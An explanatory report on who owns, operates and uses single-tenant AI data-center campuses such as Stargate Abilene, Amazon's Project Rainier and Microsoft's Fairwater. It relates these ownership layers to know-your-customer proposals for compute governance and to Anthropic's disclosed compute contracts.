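# Single-tenant AI data-center campuses: are they rented or owned, and who controls them?

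## What is a single-tenant AI campus, and what is customer verification for compute?

A data center is a building that houses, powers and cools large numbers of computers. Most people use data centers through the cloud, where a company such as Amazon or Google owns the machines and rents them to many customers at once. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, often called frontier labs, increasingly use single-tenant campuses. A single-tenant campus is a data-center site where one user gets all the computing capacity, regardless of who owns the site. Prominent examples are Stargate in Abilene, Texas, Amazon's Project Rainier and Microsoft's Fairwater.

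A campus can have one company as landlord, a second as owner of the chips and a third as the only user. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI sites, defines an AI data center as a group of nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or facility operator. The owner and operator can be different companies. For each site, Epoch AI records the chip owner and the users separately.

Most proposals for overseeing AI through its computing power ("compute") assume a simpler arrangement, in which a cloud provider deals directly with the customer it must verify. Customer verification, or KYC (from the banking term "know your customer"), is a provider's duty to establish who its customer is, keep records and sometimes report to the government. On a single-tenant campus, it is hard to say which company would have that duty or what it would learn by carrying it out.

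### The layers of a campus

From the ground up, a campus has six layers:

- Land and power: the site, its grid connection or its own generators, and the contract for electricity.
- Building: the structure, the cooling, the wiring up to the server racks, the locks and the guards.
- Chips and servers: the AI processors and the machines that hold them. The company with title to the processors is the chip owner.
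- Network: the cables and switches that join the servers to one another, and the lines that leave the site.
- Cluster software: the programs that start and stop machines, hand out jobs, watch for faults and decide who may log in.
- The work: training a model or serving it to users, along with the code, the data and the model itself.

Different companies can run different layers, so "the operator" is ambiguous unless the layer is named. A building operator keeps the power and cooling going, a hardware operator installs and repairs servers, and a cloud-service operator runs the software that provides the user with machines. Property lawyers and lenders already make this kind of distinction. *Data Centers* (2026), a leasing guide from the law firm Orrick, tells tenants to check that the landlord and its staff have run sites of similar size. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) notes that when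 a landlord borrows against a data center's rent, credit-rating agencies assess the site's manager and operator as well as the tenant, and a weak manager can limit the rating however good the lease is.

### What each contract hands over

A company that wants an AI data center can build one, lease space in one, or license servers or cloud capacity from a provider, according to *From Cloud to Compliance*, a guide by the law firm Vinson & Elkins. The various forms of leasing and licensing differ mainly in how many layers of the infrastructure the provider supplies.

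Colocation covers the bottom two. The customer rents space, power and cooling and brings its own computers. A build-to-suit lease is a similar arrangement for a whole building or site. The landlord builds to one tenant's specification, under a lease they agree before or during construction. Flexential's *Build-to-suit data centers* (2026), a vendor's page, advises ordinary businesses against this because it takes years and requires a long commitment, and the tenant's needs may well change before the building is finished. Cloud companies adopted it anyway. Data Center Frontier's *The Rise of the Build-to-Suit Cloud Data Center*, an older trade-press report, describes landlords who used to lease out shared buildings one hall at a time and had begun to supply whole buildings to a single cloud company. Its example, in Northern Virginia, had 12 megawatts of IT power (the electricity available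 to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads). Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts.

In the UK, landlords now typically provide a "powered shell", a building with basic power and cooling that the tenant fits out, according to BCLP's *Structuring shell and core data centre developments*. Tenants like this partly because it leaves them in control of their technical setup. The contract has to define where the landlord's work ends. BCLP's *Data Center Tenancy Agreements* (2026) also describes fit-out guides that limit electrical load and heat and specify how the tenant may run its cables. These guides give even a landlord who owns no computers some say over what goes into the building.

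An equipment lease covers only the machines. The lessor buys the servers and keeps title to them, and the customer pays to use them for a fixed term. The lessor may be a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to hold particular assets and the debt that financed them.

In the remaining forms, the customer rents working computers. These are types of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer runs software of its own choice on rented processing, storage or networking. In a managed cloud, the provider also runs the cluster software. With bare metal, the customer gets whole physical servers without the provider's virtualization software, which normally divides a machine among users and separates the provider's systems from the customer's. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that a bare-metal customer is responsible for all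 the software on the servers, but that the provider still controls the network.

| Contract | Land and power | Building | Chips and servers | Network | Cluster software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | Supplier | Supplier | Customer | Mostly customer | Customer |
| Build-to-suit lease | Usually supplier | Supplier, sometimes only the shell | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Equipment lease | Outside the contract | Outside the contract | Supplier has title, customer has use | Sometimes included | Customer |
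| Bare-metal rental | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Customer |
| Managed cloud | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |

The work belongs to the customer in every row. These are typical cases, and a negotiated contract can move any of the boundaries.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how ordinary cloud customers commonly pay by the hour for each processor. Nobody would build a campus for one user on those terms, so the customer usually signs some form of take-or-pay contract, which requires a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. The customer then carries much of the risk an owner would, such as idle chips and falling demand, without getting title to any of the assets.

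A single campus can involve several of these contracts. Suppose a cloud company leases a building from a landlord and servers from an SPV, then rents both to a lab as bare metal. The cloud company owns neither the building nor the chips. To the lab, the arrangement looks like a cloud service, but to the landlord it looks like a property lease, and that lease may not mention the lab.

### The case for making providers check their customers

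Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, addressed a gap in US export controls. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips remotely through a cloud service, and no rule required American providers to find out who was renting them. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such access, arguing that renting gives a government finer control than selling. A provider can see how much compute a customer is using and cut off access at any time, while an exported chip cannot be recalled. They also argued that the scheme would be useful domestically, because it would show a government which developers buy the most compute and therefore which ones to talk to about risk.

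The duties would start at a threshold of total computation, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at roughly what it took to train GPT-4. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert into a count of operations, so a provider would not need to look at the customer's code or data. Above the threshold the provider would:

- identify the company, its directors, its key staff and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), and check the answers against official registries;
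- ask what the compute is for and, where relevant, look into anyone to whom the customer sublets it;
- watch for usage that does not fit the stated purpose;
- report customers who match a government list of high-risk features, and keep records of whom it served and whom it refused.

A customer whose needs were uncertain would trigger warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would lose access at the threshold if the checks were still incomplete. The government could also order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer that broke the rules.

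Customer verification for compute is modeled on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking. Egan and Heim acknowledge that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, and that customers then learned to split their transactions to stay under the reporting limit. They still expect the burden on compute providers to be light, because so few customers buy at this scale. They add that orders this large normally go through a sales team, which may already run something like KYC to make sure the provider gets paid. This supports the case that verification is feasible, and it also means that the provider often knows the customer's name before any regulation requires it.

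Heim and colleagues expanded the proposal from identity checks to four roles for the compute provider. As a securer, the provider protects the model and the customer's data from theft, using both physical and digital security. As a record keeper, it keeps records of who used how much compute, which a regulator could request later, for example after an accident. As a verifier, it checks the customer's identity and some of what the customer reports, such as whether a job is a large training run. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws access. US policy was already moving toward identity checks. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, led to a proposed rule in 2024 that would have required US providers to identify their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted domestic frontier developers covered as well.

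In their assessment, providers can readily do some of the things on the list, such as keeping records and closing accounts, and can probably recognise very large training runs from data they already collect. Checking finer details, such as which dataset a developer used, would require access to the customer's code or data, or further progress in hardware that can prove a fact about a job without revealing the rest of it.

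### What the proposals assume about the provider

All of this requires a provider that is a separate company from the developer and can refuse it service. Egan and Heim expected such providers because frontier training takes so much hardware that most developers find it impractical to build their own data centers, so they rent. Heim and colleagues state in a footnote that they focus on entities that "own and operate data centers", which places most of the layers above under one company. They also count it as an advantage that a provider typically serves several AI firms, because a regulator can then reach many developers through a few companies. Later work, such as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), keeps the provider and developer separate, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google logging their customers' use and turning away anyone unverified.

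On a single-tenant campus, one set of checks covers only one tenant, so there is no advantage of scale. Refusing a customer also costs the campus owner more than it costs a bank with many accounts, because an owner that drops its only tenant loses all the campus's income until it finds another. Lenders are aware of this risk. Clifford Chance reports that every rating agency treats the tenant's credit as the most significant single input when it rates a bond backed by a data-center lease.

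Both papers consider the problem of close ties between compute providers and AI developers. Egan and Heim leave room for covering companies that use their own compute in-house. Heim and colleagues say that a developer should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. They single out partnerships such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, where both sides gain from fast progress and so have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Their remedies include outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and, for in-house compute, possibly direct inspection. They also mention that the workloads they have in mind run on dedicated single-tenant infrastructure. Neither paper works through the case where the provider's role is split among three or four companies, each with a part of what the scheme needs.

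*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, for the view that know-your-customer checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy rules. That worry seems much weaker for a campus with one corporate tenant than for a cloud with millions of users, because privacy law mainly protects individuals. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that working through intermediaries is necessary but insufficient, partly because people can run openly released models without the big clouds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the objection most relevant to campuses, which is that a provider's records cover only its own service, not computers that a company runs on its own premises. Whether a campus falls into that gap depends on whether its premises and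 computers are considered the provider's or the tenant's.

### Title, control and information

For oversight, asking whether a campus is rented or owned raises at least three questions: who has title to it, who can direct or stop its use, and who holds information that a regulator could ask for.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute suits regulation because it is "excludable". Anyone who wants to use a chip must either possess it or rent it from someone who does, and whoever possesses it can generally shut others out, if necessary by unplugging it. This works in an ordinary cloud, where one company owns and houses the chip, runs the network and keeps the usage records. On a single-tenant campus, possession can be split among several companies. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) might own a server that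 stands in a landlord's building, on a cloud company's network, running software that only the lab can log in to.

Whoever holds title to the chips has the right to sell them, pledge them to a lender, and take them back when a lease ends. The title holder may have no say in what the chips compute during the lease.

Directing the use of a machine and stopping it are separate powers. A building operator can cut the electricity, but it can't start a training run or choose which job to halt. A cloud-service operator may be able to close particular accounts, and on bare metal it can at least disconnect the network. The lab decides what runs from day to day. A landlord who cuts off a paying tenant would presumably breach the lease, so a government that wanted the landlord to act would need a law or an order that overrides it. Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*,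 reviewed 775 data-center projects outside the United States and argue that a government can regulate chips already installed abroad through the companies that operate the sites, if those companies are from its own country. A country may have less authority over a data center on its soil if the operator is foreign. If several companies operate different layers of one site, which government has authority could differ by layer.

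What each party knows also depends on its layer. The landlord knows its direct tenant and probably the site's power draw. It may also be able to veto the next tenant, since Clifford Chance advises that a tenant should need the landlord's consent before passing the lease to a company outside its group. This is a kind of customer screening, although its purpose is to protect the rent. The cloud-service operator has the bills and the chip-hours, and often measurements of network traffic. Only the lab routinely has the code and the data. An outsider starts with much less. Epoch AI, which studies sites from satellite and aerial photographs, can count the fans on a cooling unit in Abilene, but it warns that imagery may not show who owns the chips or who uses the data center. An SPV could identify the chip owner from its purchase records but might still not know what its chips were computing.

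## Who owns and who uses Abilene, Project Rainier and Fairwater?

The three projects split ownership and use differently. At Abilene, one group of companies owns the buildings, Oracle apparently owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. At Project Rainier, Amazon seems to supply everything except the computing work itself. Fairwater is a network of sites. Microsoft rents the buildings at one and owns the land at another, and it shares the computing capacity with other AI developers. The contracts are mostly private, so the evidence comes from company announcements, bond documents, press reports and outside estimates, which sometimes disagree.

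### Abilene: a landlord, a cloud company and a lab

Stargate's buildings in Abilene stand on the Lancium Clean Campus, which belongs to the energy and data-center developer Lancium. Crusoe, which built them, doesn't say in its announcements whether the buildings' owners bought or lease the land, so they may be leasing it from Lancium. The campus draws mainly on the regional grid, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026). It also has a 350-megawatt gas plant, which Oracle has described as a backup.

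Crusoe, funds run by the asset manager Blue Owl, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data-center investment firm, funded the buildings through a joint venture. Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion venture for the first two buildings and described them as build-to-suit, with Crusoe as designer, builder and operator. Crusoe (2025) announced that the partners had added six more buildings, bringing the total to $15 billion. Primary's share is unclear. Crusoe lists the firm as a joint sponsor, but *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), from Blue Owl's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, describes the first phase as a venture between Blue Owl and Crusoe that Primary "facilitated and advised on". TechSpot, relaying the Financial Times in May 2025, put JPMorgan's loans at $9.6 billion, nearly two-thirds of the $15 billion.

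Press reports disagree about who rents the Abilene buildings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate secured $11.6 billion for a massive data center*, Oracle leases the site for 15 years, supplies the hardware and rents server capacity to OpenAI. TechSpot reports that OpenAI holds the lease itself. The Decoder's version is much more likely, because Crusoe's 2024 announcement described the tenant as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale" company, meaning a very large cloud operator that is among the 100 largest US companies by revenue. That description fit Oracle but not OpenAI. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) uses nearly the same description for the tenant of all eight buildings. If Oracle is the tenant, OpenAI has no lease with the owners of the buildings and gets its computers through Oracle.

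The chips at Abilene probably belong to Oracle. TechSpot reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for the site, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the chip owner. This isn't certain, because Oracle has said that customers in some of its large AI contracts prepay for the processors or buy and supply them. Oracle valued such hardware at $75 billion across its contracts but did not link any of it to Abilene. Oracle would presumably own any chips that OpenAI had prepaid for, but OpenAI might have kept title to any it had supplied itself.

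Abilene also has two operators. Crusoe operates the buildings. Oracle operates the computers as part of its cloud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Oracle's *Abilene, Texas Data Center* presents the site as one of the company's own and recruits staff for its data centers. A fault in the buildings can still stop the computers. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reports that winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for days.

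#### How much of Abilene is running

The best evidence on size comes from Oracle's earnings call on September 10, 2026, when co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings "to the customer". These represent 618 megawatts, or 75% of the campus's capacity. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes the statement and Magouyrk's claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trained at the site.

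Epoch AI estimates that all eight Abilene buildings will be running by November 1, 2026, with 824 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to about 1,019,000 Nvidia H100 processors. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI inferred one by comparing photographs. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had looked seven months before Building 3's estimated start. Crusoe's figure of 1.2 gigawatts for the campus presumably includes cooling and other overheads.

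Estimates of this kind can be slightly early. Epoch AI estimated that four of the eight buildings were operating by late May, but in June The Next Web reported that Oracle said it had delivered 42% of the capacity, or slightly more than three buildings' worth. Oracle said it delivered 131,000 processors to Abilene in the quarter before the September call, while the delivered share rose from 42% to 75%. That implies just under 400,000 processors for the full campus, close to the number in the reported purchase. The cost figures are harder to reconcile, because Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the whole site at $31.2 billion, less than the $40 billion reported for the chips alone.

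#### What the Stargate company owns

Stargate is both a building program and a company meant to finance it. TechSpot reported in May 2025 that SoftBank and OpenAI would each hold 40% of the company, and that Oracle and MGX, an investment firm owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, had committed $7 billion each. At that point the company had not directly invested in any data center beyond the Texas site.

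This wording suggests that Stargate had put money into Abilene, but not what the money bought. In accounts of the site, the joint venture is the landlord, and Oracle is the tenant and owns the chips. Stargate has none of these roles. OpenAI's planned 40% stake in Stargate therefore doesn't appear to give it any title to the campus, even though the campus carries the Stargate name.

#### Microsoft next door

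In early 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand at Abilene before finalizing the lease. Tom's Hardware attributes the decision partly to failed financing talks and partly to timing, since power for the new buildings was about a year away and Nvidia would be selling a better generation of chips by then. OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure said only that the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere.

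Microsoft took over the project in March 2026. O'Brien reports that Crusoe will build two "AI factory" buildings for Microsoft beside the existing eight, with a 900-megawatt power plant, bringing the complex to ten buildings and 2.1 gigawatts. Whether Abilene has a single tenant now depends on which buildings are counted. The eight Stargate buildings have one user, but the full complex will have at least two, which compete with each other. A rule that applied to "the Abilene campus" would have to specify whether it covered the eight buildings or all ten.

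### Project Rainier: Amazon from the chip upward

Project Rainier is the computing cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its chain of ownership is much shorter. It uses Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs, and Amazon describes the cluster as part of EC2, its ordinary service for renting computers over the internet. Anthropic therefore seems to be a cloud customer in the usual legal sense, though an exceptionally large one. Amazon also advertises that it can control every level of the technology, from chip components to software and data-center design.

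Project Rainier's largest known site is at New Carlisle, in St. Joseph County, Indiana. Amazon very probably owns the land and the buildings. It treats the data centers as its own, and neither its account nor Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* mentions an outside landlord, though neither cites a deed. Epoch AI lists Amazon as the chip owner and Anthropic as the only user. Amazon confirms that Anthropic uses the cluster but does not say that this use is exclusive.

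Epoch AI estimates from satellite images, permits and press reports that New Carlisle had 1,037 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 818,000 H100s as of October 19, 2026. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which matched the seven buildings Epoch AI then counted as operational. The evidence for the most recent increase, from 910 megawatts, is weaker. Epoch AI assumed that a building starts operating five months after its roof is finished, then added four months because some cooling equipment was incomplete. Its projection of 1,925 megawatts for 2028 uses an air-quality permit from May 2026.

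New Carlisle is only part of Rainier. Amazon says the cluster spans several U.S. data centers but doesn't list them all. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) cites one unnamed source who placed it in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Nobody has published a reliable split between the states, and the published chip totals are inconsistent. Amazon put the whole cluster at nearly half a million chips, but the head of its cloud business counted about that many in Indiana alone. Albergotti gives one million, the figure Amazon uses for all the Trainium2 chips running Claude. Epoch AI's megawatt figures cover only New Carlisle, so they may understate Anthropic's total capacity in Rainier.

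Albergotti also reported that most of Rainier's chips were handling inference in October 2025, running finished models to answer users' requests. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when more requests came in. Regulators therefore can't reliably infer how much training happens at a campus from its size, even if only one frontier lab uses it.

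### Fairwater: two sites with different landlords

Fairwater is Microsoft's name for a family of AI data centers built to a common design. The first two are in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* both list Microsoft as the chip owner, but the property arrangements at the two sites differ.

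The Atlanta buildings belong to QTS, a data-center company owned by the private equity firm Blackstone. QTS bought 615 acres from the county development authority for about $154 million, according to Nelson's *QTS Buys 615 Acres in Fayetteville, Georgia*. At first, the connection with Microsoft was only an inference. When Microsoft unveiled the site in November 2025, it would not give the exact location, and QTS said it does not disclose customers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) identified the QTS campus from city records, which showed that it was the only suitable site with permission for occupancy.

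Five months later, a bond sale confirmed the connection. QTS raised $4.6 billion against the project, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Tied Data Center Bond Sale Draws $12.5 Billion Demand* (2026) named Microsoft as a tenant. The two QTS subsidiaries that issued the bond have "Fayetteville I" in their names, which also refer to data centers 1 and 2. Epoch AI counts four Fairwater buildings, so a different QTS company may own the other two. The law firm Paul Hastings (2026) calls the bond a non-recourse, single-asset bond, which means investors can look only to this project for repayment and not to QTS or Blackstone as a whole. Repayment therefore depends largely on Microsoft's rent.

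More details about a lease tend to become public when the landlord borrows from public investors. For a campus in Michigan, the credit-rating agency KBRA (2026) reported that the tenant is an Oracle subsidiary with four leases, all guaranteed by its parent company. KBRA also reported that the leases are triple-net, which means the tenant pays taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of rent. The announcements for Abilene, where the joint venture used bank-arranged construction loans, don't name the tenant.

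Microsoft owns the land at its Wisconsin campus. It bought the first 315 acres from the village of Mount Pleasant for about $50 million, according to Williamson's *Village of Mount Pleasant, Racine County complete land purchase agreement with Microsoft*, a notice from the county's economic development agency. Construction began on that parcel (The Daily Reporter, 2023). Microsoft then paid about $176 million for roughly 1,050 more acres, based on the individual prices in Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft completes purchase of 1,000 acres on Mount Pleasant site*. By 2025 it had almost 1,900 acres in the village, according to WPR's *Foxconn acquires 20 acres in Mount Pleasant, plans unclear*. Microsoft is the developer, so it almost certainly owns the buildings too.

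Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site has had 636 megawatts of IT power since June 14, 2026, and that the Wisconsin site has had 369 megawatts since April 16. The Wisconsin start date comes from a Microsoft post. The power figures, including the projection that Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, are estimated from satellite images and other evidence.

### Does "single-tenant" describe Fairwater?

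Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the network supports OpenAI, Microsoft's own Superintelligence Team, its Copilot products and "other leading AI workloads". SiliconANGLE (2025) adds the French developer Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI as users of the Atlanta site. Its list probably came from the Wall Street Journal summary by Herrera (2025), which names the same users, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence. Epoch AI lists only OpenAI and Microsoft, both as "likely".

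Even a cautious list of Fairwater's users rules out calling its computing capacity single-tenant. Microsoft designed Fairwater for one type of workload, training and running large AI models, and it can serve several customers who have that kind of work. Microsoft's managers contrast the sites with ordinary data centers, which run millions of separate applications, and describe "one complex job" spread over a huge number of chips. That job doesn't always have to belong to the same customer. Fairwater can run OpenAI's job one month and Microsoft's the next, or be divided between them. Microsoft hasn't published how it allocates the capacity.

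Fairwater Atlanta has a single tenant in the property sense, since Microsoft is the only known tenant of its four buildings. That may not be true of the whole QTS campus, because Epoch AI saw two more buildings under construction in May 2026 and could not tell whether Microsoft had rented them.

The distinction affects the case for customer verification. At Abilene, Oracle has one publicly known customer to check. Microsoft has to know which of several developers is using which machines at Fairwater, if only to bill them. It could also cut one of them off and give the capacity to another, or use it itself, which would be much harder for Oracle at Abilene. In this respect, Fairwater is closer to the ordinary cloud Egan and Heim had in mind than it is to Abilene, despite its size.

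Microsoft has also linked Fairwater's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites with dedicated fiber so that they can work on the same training run. Part of such a run would be on land Microsoft owns and part in a building it rents from QTS. Measuring one site's electricity use would not be enough to determine the size of the whole run.

In the table below, "disclosed" means a company or public body has announced the fact, "reported" means it comes from the press, "estimated" means it is Epoch AI's figure, and "inferred" means it is a conclusion from the evidence above.

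| | Abilene (Stargate) | New Carlisle (Rainier) | Fairwater Atlanta | Fairwater Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium's campus; sale or ground lease not specified | Amazon (inferred) | QTS (reported) | Microsoft (disclosed) |
| Building | Venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure (disclosed) | Amazon (inferred) | QTS subsidiaries (disclosed for data centers 1 and 2) | Microsoft (inferred) |
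| Chips | Oracle (reported, and listed by Epoch AI) | Amazon (listed by Epoch AI) | Microsoft (listed by Epoch AI) | Microsoft (listed by Epoch AI) |
| Operator | Building: Crusoe (disclosed). Hardware and cloud service: Oracle (reported) | All layers: Amazon (inferred) | Building: QTS (inferred). Hardware and cloud service: Microsoft (inferred) | All layers: Microsoft (inferred) |
| User | OpenAI (reported) | Anthropic (disclosed) | OpenAI and Microsoft (disclosed for the network); Mistral AI and xAI (reported) | OpenAI and Microsoft (disclosed for the network) |
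| Contract | 15-year lease to Oracle, which rents servers to OpenAI (reported) | Cloud service (inferred) | Lease to Microsoft (reported); cloud service to outside users (inferred) | No outside landlord; cloud service to outside users (inferred) |
| IT power | 618 MW (disclosed); 824 MW (estimated) | 1,037 MW (estimated) | 636 MW (estimated) | 369 MW (estimated) |
| Date of figure | September 10, 2026; November 1, 2026 | October 19, 2026 | June 14, 2026 | April 16, 2026 |

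## How else do AI labs get compute built for them?

Anthropic uses nearly every kind of contract between ordinary cloud rental and outright ownership, and the terms of many became public when it sold shares in 2026. It filed a prospectus on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10. It priced the shares at $83 on November 18 and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A private share sale raised another $26 billion, much of it from Anthropic's suppliers, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

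In the November 10 amendment, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 30, 2027, and payments run until 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic buys very little outright. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

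### What the $900.9 billion covers

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments start at $417 billion. They differ because they come from different drafts and leave out different things.

The $518 billion figure comes from a confidential September draft that Reuters saw and CNA reported on in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It covers six partners: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD and xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI unit. The first four account for 80% of the total. That matches Anthropic's statement that about 80% was non-cancelable or payable whether or not it used the capacity.

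Anthropic left its total blank in the October filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* added up the deals named in the filing and got $782 billion to $807 billion, including $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs, Google's AI chips, that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. Fortune's range of $542 billion to $567 billion, reported in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, is the sum of that TPU estimate and $417 billion of signed agreements.

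On November 2, Anthropic disclosed the total it had previously left blank, $895.4 billion in data-center spending commitments, about half of it due by the end of 2030. The total excludes the later TPU deliveries, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). It includes $213.8 billion that one side can terminate or that depends on conditions such as financing, buildings or regulatory approval. After the second amendment, Mint estimated that spending outside the total, for which Anthropic has no fixed dollar commitment, would be $150 billion to $175 billion. The extra $25 billion is probably mostly the AMD deal, which also has no fixed amount.

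The contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda come to about $644 billion. That leaves roughly $250 billion of the November 2 total unaccounted for, or more if Anthropic counted only the part of the SpaceX deal it can't cancel. Interest on leases may explain some of the gap. Long contracts for buildings and power probably explain much of the rest, since some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years.

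The table lists the contracts with published terms, grouped by legal form. The terms come mainly from Tom's Hardware, but Google's minimum reflects the November 2 amendment.

| Form | Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-spend cloud contract | Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Uncured material breach by Google |
| Minimum-spend cloud contract | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Uncured material breach by Amazon |
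| Minimum-spend cloud contract | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Uncured material breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
| Rented cluster | Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Missed delivery or availability targets, or uncured material breach |
| Rented cluster | Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Missed delivery milestones or uncured material breach; $34.9 billion also depends on a building lease |
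| Cancelable capacity | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice after initial periods |
| Equipment lease | Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year terms | Default only |
| Hardware supply | AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First delivery in 2027 | Uncured material breach by AMD |

### Cloud contracts with a minimum bill

Anthropic still buys some compute much as any cloud customer does. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, when demand exceeded its long-term capacity. Its total compute bill for the second quarter was $5.6 billion. Anthropic told investors that short-term capacity costs it much more than long contracts do.

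Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay contracts worth at least $276.2 billion together. If Anthropic spends less than the Google or Amazon minimum, it pays the difference. However, it pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The minimum therefore protects a supplier against idle chips but not against its own construction delays. The amounts also change quickly. Between the September draft and October, Google's minimum rose from $111.1 billion to $114.5 billion, and Microsoft's rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion.

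A minimum spend doesn't by itself reserve a particular campus. The Amazon agreement presumably covers much of Project Rainier now, but the published terms give an amount of money and a period, not a list of buildings. Readers can't tell from those terms whether Anthropic's machines fill one site in Indiana or are spread across a dozen sites shared with other customers.

Anthropic's contracts with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, are closer to renting a specific cluster. Nscale will install Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at its campus in West Virginia and provide about 460 megawatts of capacity over six years, according to CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*. Nscale can bill only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Lambda still has to lease some of the space it needs, and Anthropic apparently isn't a party to that deal.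 If Lambda doesn't secure a lease in time, either side can end $34.9 billion of the $41.3 billion contract, which would leave Anthropic without those computers.

### Capacity on SpaceX's chips

SpaceX built its Colossus and Colossus II sites to train its own AI models, and it now rents capacity there to Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's share prospectus describes a "Cloud Services Agreement" worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic signed for more capacity between May and October 2026. The price will be about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December. SpaceX owns the Nvidia processors.

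Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end. For the first of the two agreements, notice is possible from January 2027, so it could end by early April. For the second, notice is possible from March, so it could end as early as the end of May. The headline figure of $120.5 billion is what Anthropic would pay if nobody canceled. Ninety days at the full rate costs about $9.3 billion.

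The exit right gives SpaceX unusual power for a supplier of this size, because it could remove Anthropic without showing fault. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the notice periods open well before the replacement capacity arrives. Of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments, Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion to fall due by September 30, 2027. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to leave early, and would be harmed if it lost the capacity.

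### How the chip-leasing vehicle works

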